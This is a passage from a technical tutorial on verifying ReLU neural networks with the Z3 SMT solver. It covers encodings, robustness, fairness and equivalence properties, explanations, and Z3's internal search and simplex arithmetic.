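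| M | Inputs the formula allows | Largest y when a may be a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | only those where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | the whole square | 1 |
| 1000 | the whole square | 1000 |

Solving the easier problem is enough to prove y ≤ 1 when M = 1, but it only proves y ≤ 1000 when M = 1000, so the solver then has to go through the cases.

Mixed-integer solvers also compute in floating point, and they accept values of a that are only very close to whole numbers. If M is a billion and the solver accepts a = 0.000001 as 0, the constraint h ≤ M·a allows an "inactive" neuron to output 1000. Z3's exact arithmetic avoids this error, but the relaxation is still loose.

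One constant for both inequalities is wasteful when z has a lopsided range. If z lies between l and u, the last two lines can use each bound where it belongs:

```
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
h ≤ u·a
```

For a neuron with z between −0.1 and 5, the smallest valid single M is 5, and at z = 0 a fractional a then lets h reach 2.5. Using separate bounds l = −0.1 and u = 5 lowers this maximum to about 0.098. Both encodings are exact once a is 0 or 1, and the benefit of separate bounds depends on how tight they are.

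Big-M has little advantage over an if-then-else if the formula will only run in Z3. Z3 handles true/false choices directly, while big-M adds integer variables and a constant that can invalidate the proof if it is too small. Big-M is useful when the same formula also has to run on a mixed-integer solver.

### Named variables or one nested expression

`encode` gives every neuron a variable. The alternative is to substitute each layer's expressions into the next, so that only the inputs remain unknown:

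```python
def nested(layers, x):
    h = list(x)
    for i, (W, b) in enumerate(layers, start=1):
        h = [weighted_sum(W[j], h, b[j]) for j in range(len(b))]
        if i < len(layers):
            h = [relu(z) for z in h]
    return h
```

For the example network the two styles look like this:

```
named:    h1 = If(x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2, 0)
          h2 = If(x2 − x1 ≥ 0, x2 − x1, 0)
          y  = h1 + h2

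nested:   y  = If(x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2, 0) + If(x2 − x1 ≥ 0, x2 − x1, 0)
```

Written out in full, the nested form grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each `If` contains z twice, and each z contains every neuron of the previous layer. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the text for one output would mention first-layer neurons 50 × 100⁵ times, or 500 billion. Z3 avoids this in memory by storing each distinct subexpression once and referring to it wherever it appears. Code that walks through the expression without similar sharing, such as a home-made printer, will take impractically long.

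Named variables keep the formula small, and Bollig relies on them to show that the translation takes polynomial time. They also make answers easier to read, since a satisfying assignment lists the value of every neuron, and they let later conditions refer to individual neurons, for example to bound one. Katz and colleagues use two variables per neuron, one for the value z before the ReLU and one for the value after it. This is convenient for the disjunction and big-M encodings, where z appears several times.

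The nested form suits small networks and quick experiments. Substituting numbers for the inputs and simplifying gives the output without calling the solver.

### Layers that fit exactly, and layers that don't

A layer fits if it is piecewise linear, and several common layers besides ReLU qualify.

**Convolution** slides a small set of weights, the filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Bollig notes that it is a dense layer in which most weights are 0 and the others repeat. A 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image with no padding has 26 × 26 = 676 output positions, so the equivalent dense matrix has 529,984 entries, of which at most 6,084 are nonzero. `weighted_sum` skips the zeros, which keeps the formula small.

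**Max-pooling** keeps the largest value in a small window. For two values it can reuse the ReLU, because max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v). For any number of values, it is enough to require that the result is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them:

```python
And(m >= u1, m >= u2, m >= u3, m >= u4,
    Or(m == u1, m == u2, m == u3, m == u4))
```

Each window adds choices for the solver, just as a ReLU does. Average-pooling adds none, since an average is a weighted sum.

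**Batch normalisation** rescales a neuron's value. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, so the calculation divides one unknown by another. At inference it uses a stored mean μ and variance v instead, along with trained constants γ and β and a small constant ε:

```
output = γ · (z − μ) / √(v + ε) + β
```

In the batch normalization formula γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β, everything except z is a fixed number, so the formula is affine in z. With γ = 2, μ = 3, v + ε = 4 and β = 1, for example, it simplifies to z − 2. The square root is usually irrational, so one has to compute the slope γ/√(v + ε) in floating point and pass the result to Z3 exactly. The framework also rounds the slope, though perhaps not identically. The translation test will catch a network left in training mode.

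**Residual connections** add a layer's input to its output, h + F(h). The sum of two piecewise-linear functions is piecewise linear, and in Z3Py the connection takes one extra addition. Named variables help because h appears in both terms.

The **sigmoid**, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has no straight pieces, so a linear formula can only approximate it. The same is true of **softmax**, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of them all.

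Sigmoid and softmax often appear only in the last layer, where one can sometimes leave them out. The sigmoid increases with z, so "the output exceeds 0.5" means the same as z > 0. Softmax divides every e^(zᵢ) by the same positive sum, so the largest score always gets the largest probability. A query about which class wins can therefore use the scores directly, but a query about the network's confidence cannot always do so. With two classes, "the first has probability at least 0.9" means z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln 9, which is linear, though one has to round the irrational constant ln 9 in the safe direction. With three classes, the same condition means e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) ≤ 1/9, which is not linear.

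**Attention**, the main operation in a transformer, compares pairs of positions in the input by multiplying two sets of activations, applies softmax to the results, and multiplies by a third set. Fixing the activation pattern of a ReLU network leaves only linear arithmetic, but no similar choice of cases removes attention's products, such as u·v, which are not affine on any region. Z3 accepts products of unknowns, but they take the problem out of linear real arithmetic, and the exponentials in softmax make the query harder still.

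### A published example from start to finish

One published example fits a Keras network to the fourth Chebyshev polynomial, 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1, which rises and falls between −1 and 1. A polynomial is a useful target because it specifies the correct output exactly for each input. Most networks have no such specification. For example, nobody can write a formula for whether a picture shows a horse.

The network has one input, hidden layers of 20 and 25 ReLUs, and one output, for a total of 591 weights and biases. It is trained for 100 epochs on 1,000 evenly spaced points. The code extracts the weights with `get_weights` and builds the formula in the nested style. Each layer is one line of NumPy, such as `w1.T @ x + b1`, where `x` is an array that holds a Z3 variable instead of a number. An error message revealed that Keras's weights are transposed, but it appeared only because the layers had different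 sizes.

A polynomial written as an ordinary Python function accepts both numbers and Z3 variables, so the same function supplies the training data and the specification. Z3 searches for an x between −1 and 1 where the network and the polynomial differ by at least 0.5. The reported errors are around 0.5 at the two ends of the interval. If Z3 returns `sat`, the code converts the x it found to a float, runs the Keras network on it, and prints the actual error.

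Three details need care in a larger project. NumPy converts the 32-bit weights to Python floats on the way into Z3, so the formula uses their printed digits rather than their exact values. The difference is harmless at a tolerance of 0.5. The code that converts Z3's answer assumes it is a fraction. But the x⁴ in the specification makes the query nonlinear, so Z3 may return an irrational number such as √2/2, which has no numerator to read. The code compares the formula with the network only at a counterexample, so the translation is untested when Z3 returns `unsat`, the case where a mistake in it would do the most harm.

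## Stating the property to be checked

Each query combines the network's formula with a region of inputs and the negation of a property. `encode` supplies the network. The region and the property are ordinary conditions on the input and output variables, and a short function can do the rest:

```python
from z3 import Abs, BoolVal, Not, Optimize

def find_violation(solver, region, prop):
    solver.push()
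    solver.add(region)
    solver.add(Not(prop))
    reply = solver.check()
    found = solver.model() if reply == sat else None
    solver.pop()
    return reply, found

x = Reals('x1 x2')
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)                  # the example network
square = [And(v >= 0, v <= 1) for v in x]

print(find_violation(s, square, y[0] <= 1))          # (unsat, None)
print(find_violation(s, square, y[0] <= Q(9, 10)))   # (sat, [x1 = 1, x2 = 0, ...])
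```

The second property fails only in two corner triangles that make up 1% of the square, and Z3 may return any point in them.

Writing the property as it should hold and letting `Not` negate it is safer than negating it by hand. For 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.9, the violation is "y < 0.1 or y > 0.9". Someone who writes "and" by mistake gets a condition that no number meets, so Z3 returns `unsat` for every network.

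### Bounds and local robustness

An output bound such as y ≤ 1 limits the output over a whole region. Local robustness concerns classifiers, which compute one score per class and usually choose the class with the highest score. It starts from a known input x0 with class c and requires that nearby inputs get the same class:

```
region:      |xᵢ − x0ᵢ| ≤ δ   for every input i
property:    y_c > y_k        for every other class k
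violation:   y_k ≥ y_c        for some other class k
```

Here δ is the most that any single input may change. A limit on the total change, the sum of |xᵢ − x0ᵢ|, can also be expressed in linear arithmetic, because an absolute value can be written as an if-then-else. A limit on straight-line distance involves squares, so it needs nonlinear arithmetic.

A single query can cover all the rival classes with `Or`, or each rival can have its own query. With ten classes, the second option takes nine queries, which can run on separate machines. A `sat` result from any of them refutes the property.

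Suppose the example network classifies its inputs as "different" when y > 0.5 and "similar" otherwise. At (0.9, 0.2) the output is 0.7. Lowering x1 by δ and raising x2 by δ reduces the output by 2δ, so the class stays "different" for every δ below 0.1. At δ = 0.1 the input is (0.8, 0.3), the output is exactly 0.5, and the class changes to "similar".

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the result covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and that someone has to choose δ for each input, because a point near the boundary between two classes can't be expected to tolerate much change. They suggest requiring instead that each score stay within ε of its value at x0. This requirement also makes sense near a boundary, and checking it still needs only one copy of the network.

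### A real specification: ACAS Xu property 3

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues checked a prototype made of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, with one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs and computes five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the *lowest* score.

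Property 3 covers an aircraft directly ahead that is flying towards the drone. In that situation, the network must not choose "clear of conflict".

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | direction in which the other aircraft lies | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| ψ | its heading relative to the drone's | at least 3.10 radians |
| v_own | the drone's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
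| v_int | the other aircraft's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. In Z3Py, with the outputs in the order listed above, the property becomes:

```python
rho, theta, psi, v_own, v_int = x
region = [rho >= 1500, rho <= 1800,
          theta >= Q(-6, 100), theta <= Q(6, 100),
          psi >= Q(310, 100), psi <= Q(3141593, 1000000),
          v_own >= 980, v_own <= 1200,
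          v_int >= 960, v_int <= 1200]
prop = Or([y[k] < y[0] for k in range(1, 5)])
```

The upper limits on the speeds come from Katz and colleagues' other properties. The limit on ψ is π, rounded up so that no headings are excluded. If the network takes rescaled inputs, the formula must rescale them the same way.

The property held on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They used their specialised solver, Reluplex, because Z3 is too slow for networks of this size. However, the formula covers fewer cases than its description. Headings run from −π to π, and both ends of that range mean "straight towards the drone". An aircraft with ψ = −3.12 is on nearly the same course as one with ψ = 3.12, but the formula excludes it. Covering both requires `Or(psi >= Q(310, 100), psi <= Q(-310, 100))` and a lower limit of −π.

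A counterexample can also expose a fault in the specification. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

### Comparing two inputs

Some properties relate the outputs for two different inputs, x and x′. The formula then contains the network twice, with the same weights and different variable names:

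```
global robustness     |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i
                      violation: |yₖ − y′ₖ| ≥ ε for some output k

monotonicity          xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, all other inputs equal
                      violation: y > y′

individual fairness   all inputs equal except protected ones, such as race or sex
                      violation: x and x′ get different decisions
```

Global robustness on the example network, with δ = 0.1, looks like this:

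```python
a, b = Reals('a1 a2'), Reals('b1 b2')
t = Solver()
ya, yb = encode(layers, a, t, 'a'), encode(layers, b, t, 'b')
region = ([And(v >= 0, v <= 1) for v in a + b] +
          [Abs(p - q) <= Q(1, 10) for p, q in zip(a, b)])
change = Abs(ya[0] - yb[0])

print(find_violation(t, region, change <= Q(1, 5))[0])   # unsat
print(find_violation(t, region, change < Q(1, 5))[0])    # sat
```

The output can change by 0.2 but no more. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) give 0 and 0.2, so the property is true with "at most 0.2" and false with "less than 0.2".

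The network is not monotone in x1 on the whole square, because raising x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 = 1 lowers y from 1 to 0. It is monotone where x1 ≥ x2, since y = x1 − x2 there.

Global robustness queries are much harder than local ones because they contain twice as many ReLUs and their larger input region leaves more of those ReLUs unstable. In 2017 Reluplex could check local robustness on networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only on networks with a few dozen.

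### Fairness: Fairify

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) used Z3 to check individual fairness on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. The networks predicted whether a bank's client would accept an offer, whether a borrower was a good risk, or whether a person earned more than $50,000. The limits on each input came from the training data. The formula does not need a constraint that the protected inputs differ, since identical inputs always get identical outputs.

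With the plain formula and a limit of 30 hours, Z3 settled one of the 25 networks. Fairify divides the region into boxes and, for each box, removes the neurons it can prove inactive throughout. It then gives Z3 100 seconds to check the remaining network on that box. With 30 minutes per network, Fairify settled 19, all with `sat`, so it found unfair pairs but proved no network fair. Doubling the time limits and using smaller boxes settled three more, again with `sat`.

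A single unfair pair proves that a network is unfair, but proving it fair requires `unsat` for every box. Fairify covered less than 5% of the 16,000 boxes for the census networks within the limit. Each `unsat` answer still proves fairness within its box, which can help a developer find where the network needs more training.

When Z3 runs out of time on a box, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive on 1,000 simulated inputs and had small values. This can change the network's outputs, so a proof covers only the reduced network, and the developer would have to deploy that network for the proof to apply. A counterexample has to be tested on the original network.

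Biswas and Rajan also checked a stricter version, in which two people count as similar even if, for example, their ages differ by up to five years. A targeted version covers only one group, such as people with a particular level of education. The more recent *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds individual fairness into training, on the grounds that verification does not improve an unfair network.

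### Equivalence of two networks

A developer who replaces a large network with a smaller one may want proof that they behave alike. The two networks share the same input variables, and the violation depends on what "alike" means:

```
identical outputs    yₖ ≠ y′ₖ for some output k
within ε             |yₖ − y′ₖ| ≥ ε for some output k
same class           the two networks choose different classes
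```

For instance, this network also computes the distance between x1 and x2 on the unit square:

```
g1 = max(0, x1 − x2),   g2 = max(0, x1),   g3 = max(0, x2)
y′ = 2·g1 − g2 + g3
```

Z3 returns `unsat` for y ≠ y′ on the square, so the two networks agree there. At (−1, 0), which is outside the square, the example network gives 1 and this one gives 0.

A property that requires two outputs to have the "same class" needs a rule for ties. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) assigns a tie to the lower-numbered class, while Bollig compares the sets of top-scoring classes. Scores of (1, 1) and (2, 1) therefore count as the same class under the first rule but not the second. The formula should use the same rule as the deployed code.

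Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran Z3 on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per query. In one experiment they trained networks to detect three consecutive 1s in a string of ten bits, and compared networks with one hidden layer against networks with two. The four smallest pairs gave these results:

| Hidden neurons | Score differences add up to less than 5 | Each score differs by less than 10 | Same class |
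|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 5 + 5 | proved, 35 s | proved, 48 s | refuted, 0.2 s |
| 20 against 10 + 10 | refuted, 0.2 s | proved, 157 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| 35 against 15 + 15 | proved, 385 s | proved, 531 s | proved, 182 s |
| 50 against 20 + 20 | refuted, 245 s | no answer | refuted, 86 s |

A proof can mean little when ε is large. In the first row, the scores of the two smallest networks always differ by less than 5 in total, but the networks choose different classes for some input. Eleftheriadis and colleagues picked large values of ε because the final layer did not keep the two networks' scores on the same scale.

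Z3 usually found counterexamples quickly, but its proofs were slow or never finished. It refuted "same class" within two minutes for four of five pairs of networks that classify handwritten digits, and ran out of memory on the fifth. Comparing a network of 7,960 parameters with an exact copy of itself took under three seconds. After one randomly chosen parameter was changed, Z3 still proved the two ε properties in 30 seconds but could not prove or refute "same class". After two parameters were changed, it proved none of the three properties within ten minutes.

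### Explaining a single decision

An abductive explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee a network's decision, whatever values the other features take. A violation is an input in the region that matches the original input on those features but gets a different decision.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find such a set by starting with all the features and trying to free them one at a time:

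```python
def explain(solver, x, point, region, prop):
    keep = list(range(len(x)))
    for i in range(len(x)):
        fewer = [k for k in keep if k != i]
        fixed = [x[k] == point[k] for k in fewer]
        if find_violation(solver, region + fixed, prop)[0] == unsat:
            keep = fewer
    return keep

print(explain(s, x, [Q(1, 2), Q(1, 5)], square, y[0] <= Q(1, 2)))   # [0]
```

At (0.5, 0.2) the example network's output is 0.3, so the class is "similar". Fixing x1 = 0.5 guarantees this class, because no x2 between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. Fixing only x2 = 0.2 does not guarantee it, since x1 could be 1.

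This method uses one query per feature, and no feature in the result can be dropped. It does not always find the *smallest* set, and finding that set can take exponentially many queries. The result can depend on the order in which the code tries to free the features. At (0.5, 0.5) either feature alone is enough, and the code keeps whichever it tries to free last.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on data with 9 to 32 features. The explanations kept about 60% of the features on average. They were much shorter for a network that predicts a US politician's party from 16 votes, where three to five votes were enough in one example. Yices2 was the fastest of the four SMT solvers the researchers tried, which included Z3, but a mixed-integer solver was faster on most of the data. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the mixed-integer solver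 took about 53 seconds per explanation, and no SMT solver finished one within an hour.

Later work uses specialised verifiers to handle much larger networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explain decisions of an image classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing each pixel to change by a limited amount. The usual method keeps a feature when its query times out, so explanations of large networks include many features that may not matter. De Palma and colleagues therefore list the features for which the verifier found a counterexample separately from those for which it found no answer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation needed for each query by merging neurons that behave alike, and *FAME* (2026) removes the need to choose an order for testing features.

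### Finding the largest output

Z3's `Optimize` class accepts the same conditions as `Solver` and can also maximise an expression:

```python
o = Optimize()
y_max = encode(layers, x, o)
o.add(square)
top = o.maximize(y_max[0])
print(o.check())        # sat
print(o.upper(top))     # 1
```

If the output can grow without bound over the region, Z3 reports infinity, according to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization* guide. A strict inequality can leave the output with no largest value. With x1 < 1 in place of x1 ≤ 1, and x2 fixed at 0, the output can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Z3 should then report `1 + -1*epsilon`, where epsilon is an infinitely small positive number.

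By default, `Optimize` handles several objectives in order of priority, so asking for a minimum after a maximum gives the minimum only among the inputs that reach the maximum. The "box" setting that Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein describe finds each optimum independently, so it is the right choice for finding the range of an output.

A plain `Solver` can find a maximum by binary search. For the example network, y is 0 at (0, 0), and adding up the ranges of the two neurons shows that it never exceeds 2. Z3 returns `unsat` for y > 1, so the maximum lies between 0 and 1. It then returns `sat` for y > 0.5, perhaps with an input where y = 0.8, so the maximum lies between 0.8 and 1. Each query at least halves the interval, so 21 queries narrow its width from 2 to less than a millionth. If Z3 returns `unknown`, the interval found so far is still valid. The same method finds the largest safe δ for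 local robustness, because a property that holds for one δ also holds for every smaller one.

A maximum from `Optimize` is worth checking with two ordinary queries. For a maximum of 1, y > 1 should be `unsat` and y ≥ 1 should be `sat`. In 2026 the developers fixed a bug that had made Z3's *opt* component report 0 as the maximum of a number r with r < 1.

### Finding the conditions that mattered

After an `unsat`, Z3 can list conditions that contradict each other, called an unsat core. Bjørner (2025), in *Programming Z3*, notes that a core contains only conditions that the user has chosen to track, so each one needs a name:

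```python
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)
limits = {'x1_min': x[0] >= 0, 'x1_max': x[0] <= 1,
          'x2_min': x[1] >= 0, 'x2_max': x[1] <= 1}
for name, condition in limits.items():
    s.assert_and_track(condition, name)
s.add(Real('n_1_1') > 1)       # can the first neuron exceed 1?
print(s.check())               # unsat
print(s.unsat_core())          # [x1_max, x2_min]
```

The first neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2), so only the upper limit on x1 and the lower limit on x2 matter. The proof therefore also covers inputs outside the square, such as x1 = −5 and x2 = 40. The proof does not need any condition outside the core, and some conditions in the core may also be unnecessary, because Z3 does not always return a minimal core.

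Unsat cores can also speed up the search for an explanation. If each condition that fixes a feature has a name, one query shows which features Z3 used, and the search can free all the others at once.

### Mistakes in the specification

A contradictory region proves everything. Suppose a network expects distances rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, and someone adds both that range and the original limit of at least 1,500 feet. No input meets both conditions, so Z3 returns `unsat` for any property at all. Such a proof is called vacuous. The cure is to check a property that is always false, which every input violates:

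```python
print(find_violation(s, region, BoolVal(False))[0])   # must be sat
```

This detects an empty region but not one that is too small, like the ACAS Xu region that omits half of the head-on courses. Testing a few inputs that should be in the region is a good way to find such gaps. It also helps to tighten the property until it fails. If y ≤ 1 gives `unsat` and y ≤ 0.9 does too, even though the network is known to output 0.95 for an input that should be in the region, the query is wrong.

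Mistakes with strict inequalities usually concern ties. Katz and colleagues assign an input to a class only if that class's score is strictly higher than all the others, and they search for an input assigned to a rival class. If the original class and a rival tie for the highest score, the input belongs to neither, so the search misses this violation of robustness. Similarly, Fairify's formula requires one negative output and one positive output, so it misses a pair with outputs of 0 and 3 even if the deployed classifier treats 0 as a "no". Writing the violation as `(y1 > 0) != (y2 > 0)` covers every case for a classifier that returns "yes" only for outputs above 0.

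A region can also contain inputs that could never occur. One of Fairify's unfair pairs is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. The census data Fairify uses record education twice, as a category and as a number, but the formula lets the two vary independently, so a person can have a doctorate in one and a few years of school in the other. Categories stored as numbers cause a similar problem, because a real-valued variable for race could take the value 0.5 unless the formula restricts it to whole numbers.

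A property that holds on a large region also holds on the realistic part of it, so including unrealistic inputs does not invalidate a proof. However, these inputs make a proof harder to obtain and can produce counterexamples that nobody needs to fix. Extra conditions, such as one that ties the two education inputs together, can exclude some unrealistic inputs. Each condition should exclude only inputs that cannot occur, because the proof will not cover the excluded inputs.

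## How Z3 searches for an answer

When a program calls `check`, Z3's default engine alternates between a search component and an arithmetic solver. The search component sets the comparisons in the formula, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0, to true or false. The arithmetic solver tests whether any values of the variables satisfy those choices. If none do, it returns the comparisons that conflict, and the search component turns them into a new condition that rules out the same combination for the rest of the search. This method is called CDCL(T), short for conflict-driven clause learning with a theory T, which here is linear real arithmetic.

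### From "if" to clauses

Z3's search engine works on clauses, which are lists of conditions where at least one must hold. Each condition is either an atom (a comparison that is true or false) or the negation of an atom. An if-then-else is not a clause, so Z3 has to translate it into clauses. Bjørner and de Moura (2008), in *SMT Solvers in Program Analysis and Verification*, replace a maximum with a new variable and two implications, the same form as the translated `if` in the discount function.

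For the example network and the query "y > 1", write p for x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and q for x2 − x1 ≥ 0. The implication "if p then A" means the same as "not p or A", so the formula becomes:

```
not p  or  h1 = x1 − x2
p      or  h1 = 0
not q  or  h2 = x2 − x1
q      or  h2 = 0
y = h1 + h2
y > 1
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
```

The last three lines contain no "or", so they hold on every branch of the search.

For formulas in pure linear real arithmetic, the settings in Z3's source file *smt params* turn on this removal of if-then-else terms. They also make Z3 replace an equality such as h1 = 0 with h1 ≤ 0 and h1 ≥ 0, which suits an arithmetic solver that works with upper and lower bounds.

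The other way of writing a ReLU, `Or(And(z >= 0, h == z), And(z < 0, h == 0))`, takes an extra step because each `And` sits inside an `Or`. Z3 introduces a new atom for each `And`. If a stands for the first one, three clauses tie it to its meaning:

```
not a  or  z ≥ 0
not a  or  h = z
a      or  not (z ≥ 0)  or  not (h = z)
```

According to Bjørner and de Moura, the clauses produced by this kind of translation take up at most four times the space of the original formula. The disjunction therefore reaches the search engine in much the same form as the if-then-else, with a few more atoms per neuron.

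### The query y > 1 from start to finish

The search engine builds its assignment one atom at a time. When all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the remaining one has to be true, so the engine makes it true. When no clause forces anything, the engine guesses the value of an atom and can undo the guess later.

Suppose Z3 begins by guessing that p is true. The clause "not p or h1 = x1 − x2" then forces h1 = x1 − x2. The arithmetic solver finds no contradiction, because h2 can still take any value.

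Next, suppose the engine guesses that q is true, which forces h2 = x2 − x1. Now y = (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1) = 0, and this contradicts y > 1. The arithmetic solver returns the two equalities that clash, h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x2 − x1. It can leave out y > 1 because that condition always holds. The engine traces each equality back to the guess that forced it and learns a clause:

```
not p  or  not q
```

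The engine undoes the guess about q and keeps p. The new clause forces q to be false, so h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2. That difference is at most 1 on the input square, which is another contradiction and gives another clause:

```
not p  or  q
```

If p were true, one of these clauses would require q to be false and the other would require q to be true. Together they imply `not p`, which no longer depends on any guess.

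With p false, h1 = 0. Since x1 − x2 is negative, x2 − x1 is positive, so q must be true and h2 = x2 − x1. Then y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1. The engine has no guess left to undo, so it returns `unsat`.

The search needed three contradictions, which match the three cases of the hand proof in the first section. In a larger network, the clauses save work that a case-by-case proof would repeat. In a network of 300 neurons, the clause "not p or not q" rules out every activation pattern in which both neurons are active, a quarter of the total. A clause with k conditions rules out one pattern in 2ᵏ, so short clauses rule out far more patterns than long ones.

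Z3Py can print the clauses as they arise:

```python
from z3 import OnClause
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)
s.add(square + [y[0] > 1])
OnClause(s, lambda reason, deps, clause: print(reason, clause))
print(s.check())              # unsat
```

The output lists the clauses that the engine takes from the formula, derives, or deletes. It will not match the trace above line by line, because Z3 simplifies the formula first and chooses its own guesses.

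### Checking the arithmetic with simplex

The arithmetic solver uses the dual simplex method. Bjørner and colleagues describe in their draft *Z3 Internals* how Z3 gives each sum in the formula a variable of its own and stores the definitions as the rows of a table, the tableau. For the example query the rows could be:

```
s  = x1 − x2
d1 = h1 − x1 + x2
d2 = h2 + x1 − x2
y  = h1 + h2
```

Every comparison is now a bound on a single variable. The atom p is s ≥ 0, q is s ≤ 0, and h1 = x1 − x2 becomes d1 = 0. The definitions stay the same throughout the search. A guess adds bounds, and undoing the guess removes them. Removing a bound takes almost no work, because values that satisfied the tighter bounds also satisfy the looser ones.

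The variables on the left of the rows are called basic, and their values are determined by those on the right. The solver keeps the variables on the right within their bounds. If a variable on the left is out of bounds, the solver looks for one on the right that can still move in the direction that would correct it, then swaps the two in a step called a pivot.

Take the branch where p is true and q is false. There h2 = 0 and h1 = x1 − x2, so the rows reduce to y = x1 − x2:

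```
bounds:      0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,   y > 1

row:         y = x1 − x2
values:      x1 = 0,  x2 = 0,  y = 0          y is too small

pivot:       x1 = y + x2
values:      y = 1 + ε,  x2 = 0,  x1 = 1 + ε  x1 is too large
```

The solver treats the strict bound y > 1 as y ≥ 1 + ε, where ε is infinitely small. After the pivot, x1 can fall only if y or x2 falls, and both are already at their lower bounds. No values can satisfy all the constraints, so the solver stops.

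According to *Internals of Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3* (Bjørner and Nachmanson, 2025), a row in general proves a contradiction when its left-hand variable is out of bounds and every variable on the right is already at the bound that brings the left-hand variable closest to its allowed range. The explanation consists of the bounds involved, here y > 1, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 1. Anyone can check it by adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0, which gives x1 − x2 ≤ 1, so y cannot exceed 1. Other contradictions may require multiplying some inequalities by positive numbers first, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers always exist.

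For the query y > 0.9, the same pivot gives x1 = 0.9 + ε, and every variable is now within its bounds. Z3 can then return `sat` after replacing ε with a small ordinary number, such as 0.05, which gives x1 = 0.95 with x2 = 0. Simplex looks for solutions at the corners of the allowed region, so Bjørner and colleagues warn that users have little control over which values Z3 returns.

After a pivot rewrites one row as x1 = y + x2, the solver has to replace x1 with y + x2 in every other row of the tableau that contains x1. For example, the row s = x1 − x2 becomes s = y.

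### Settling an atom without a guess

The arithmetic solver can also work out the value of an atom before the search engine has to guess it, sometimes from another atom about the same variable. If x ≥ 3 is true, so is x ≥ 2. Z3 adds these implications as clauses in advance because, according to Bjørner and Nachmanson, the search engine applies them much more efficiently than the arithmetic solver could derive them. In the example, p and q are both bounds on s, and every number is at least 0 or at most 0, so Z3 adds the clause "p or q". This clause made q true in the last step of the trace.

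The solver also derives bounds from rows of the tableau. For example, x − 2y = 0 and y ≥ 1 imply x ≥ 2. For each variable in a row, the solver checks whether the bounds on the other variables imply a tighter bound on it, and uses the result to determine whether atoms are true or false.

This can shorten the trace. After the engine guesses that p is true, h1 equals s, which is at most 1 because of the input limits. Since h1 + h2 has to exceed 1, h2 must be positive. The atom h2 = 0 is therefore false, and the clause "q or h2 = 0" forces q to be true. Then h2 equals −s, which is at most 0, and this contradicts h2 being positive. The engine can learn `not p` after one guess instead of two.

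Bound propagation helps more when the input region is smaller. For example, if x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4, then s is at least 0.1. Bound propagation makes p true and q false before Z3 makes any guess, and Z3 then needs only one run of simplex to answer the query.

However, bounds do not pass through a ReLU until its atom is assigned true or false. Suppose the example network had a second-layer neuron computing max(0, h1 + h2 + 1). Its weighted sum is always at least 1 because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the neuron is always active. But the formula has no separate clause h1 ≥ 0, and its clauses constrain h1 only once p is true or false. Until then, neither h1 nor the second-layer sum has bounds, and the engine may waste a guess on the neuron being inactive.

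### Exact fractions and what they cost

Z3 stores every number in the tableau as an exact fraction, with as many digits as it needs. The largest output of the example network is exactly 1, so Z3 returns `unsat` for y > 1 and `sat` for y ≥ 1. A solver that uses floating-point arithmetic has to tolerate small constraint violations because of rounding error, so it cannot reliably separate these two queries.

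Exact fractions become long quickly. Take two weighted sums:

```
u = 0.1·x1 + 0.3·x2
v = 0.7·x1 + 0.2·x2
```

A pivot swaps u and x1. With the weights as written, x1 = 10u − 3·x2, and the other row becomes v = 7u − 1.9·x2. If the weights are the 32-bit numbers that a network actually stores, the coefficients of x2 are:

| Row | With decimal weights | With the stored 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
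| x1 | −3 | −40265320/13421773 |
| v | −1.9 | −1711367895981751/900719938895872 |

One pivot has turned weights with eight- or nine-digit numerators and denominators into a fraction with a 16-digit numerator and a 15-digit denominator. In later pivots the solver multiplies these fractions together. After a hundred pivots that each bring in a new variable, a single entry can have several hundred digits. A processor multiplies two floating-point numbers in one instruction, but it needs thousands of instructions to multiply two fractions of that size.

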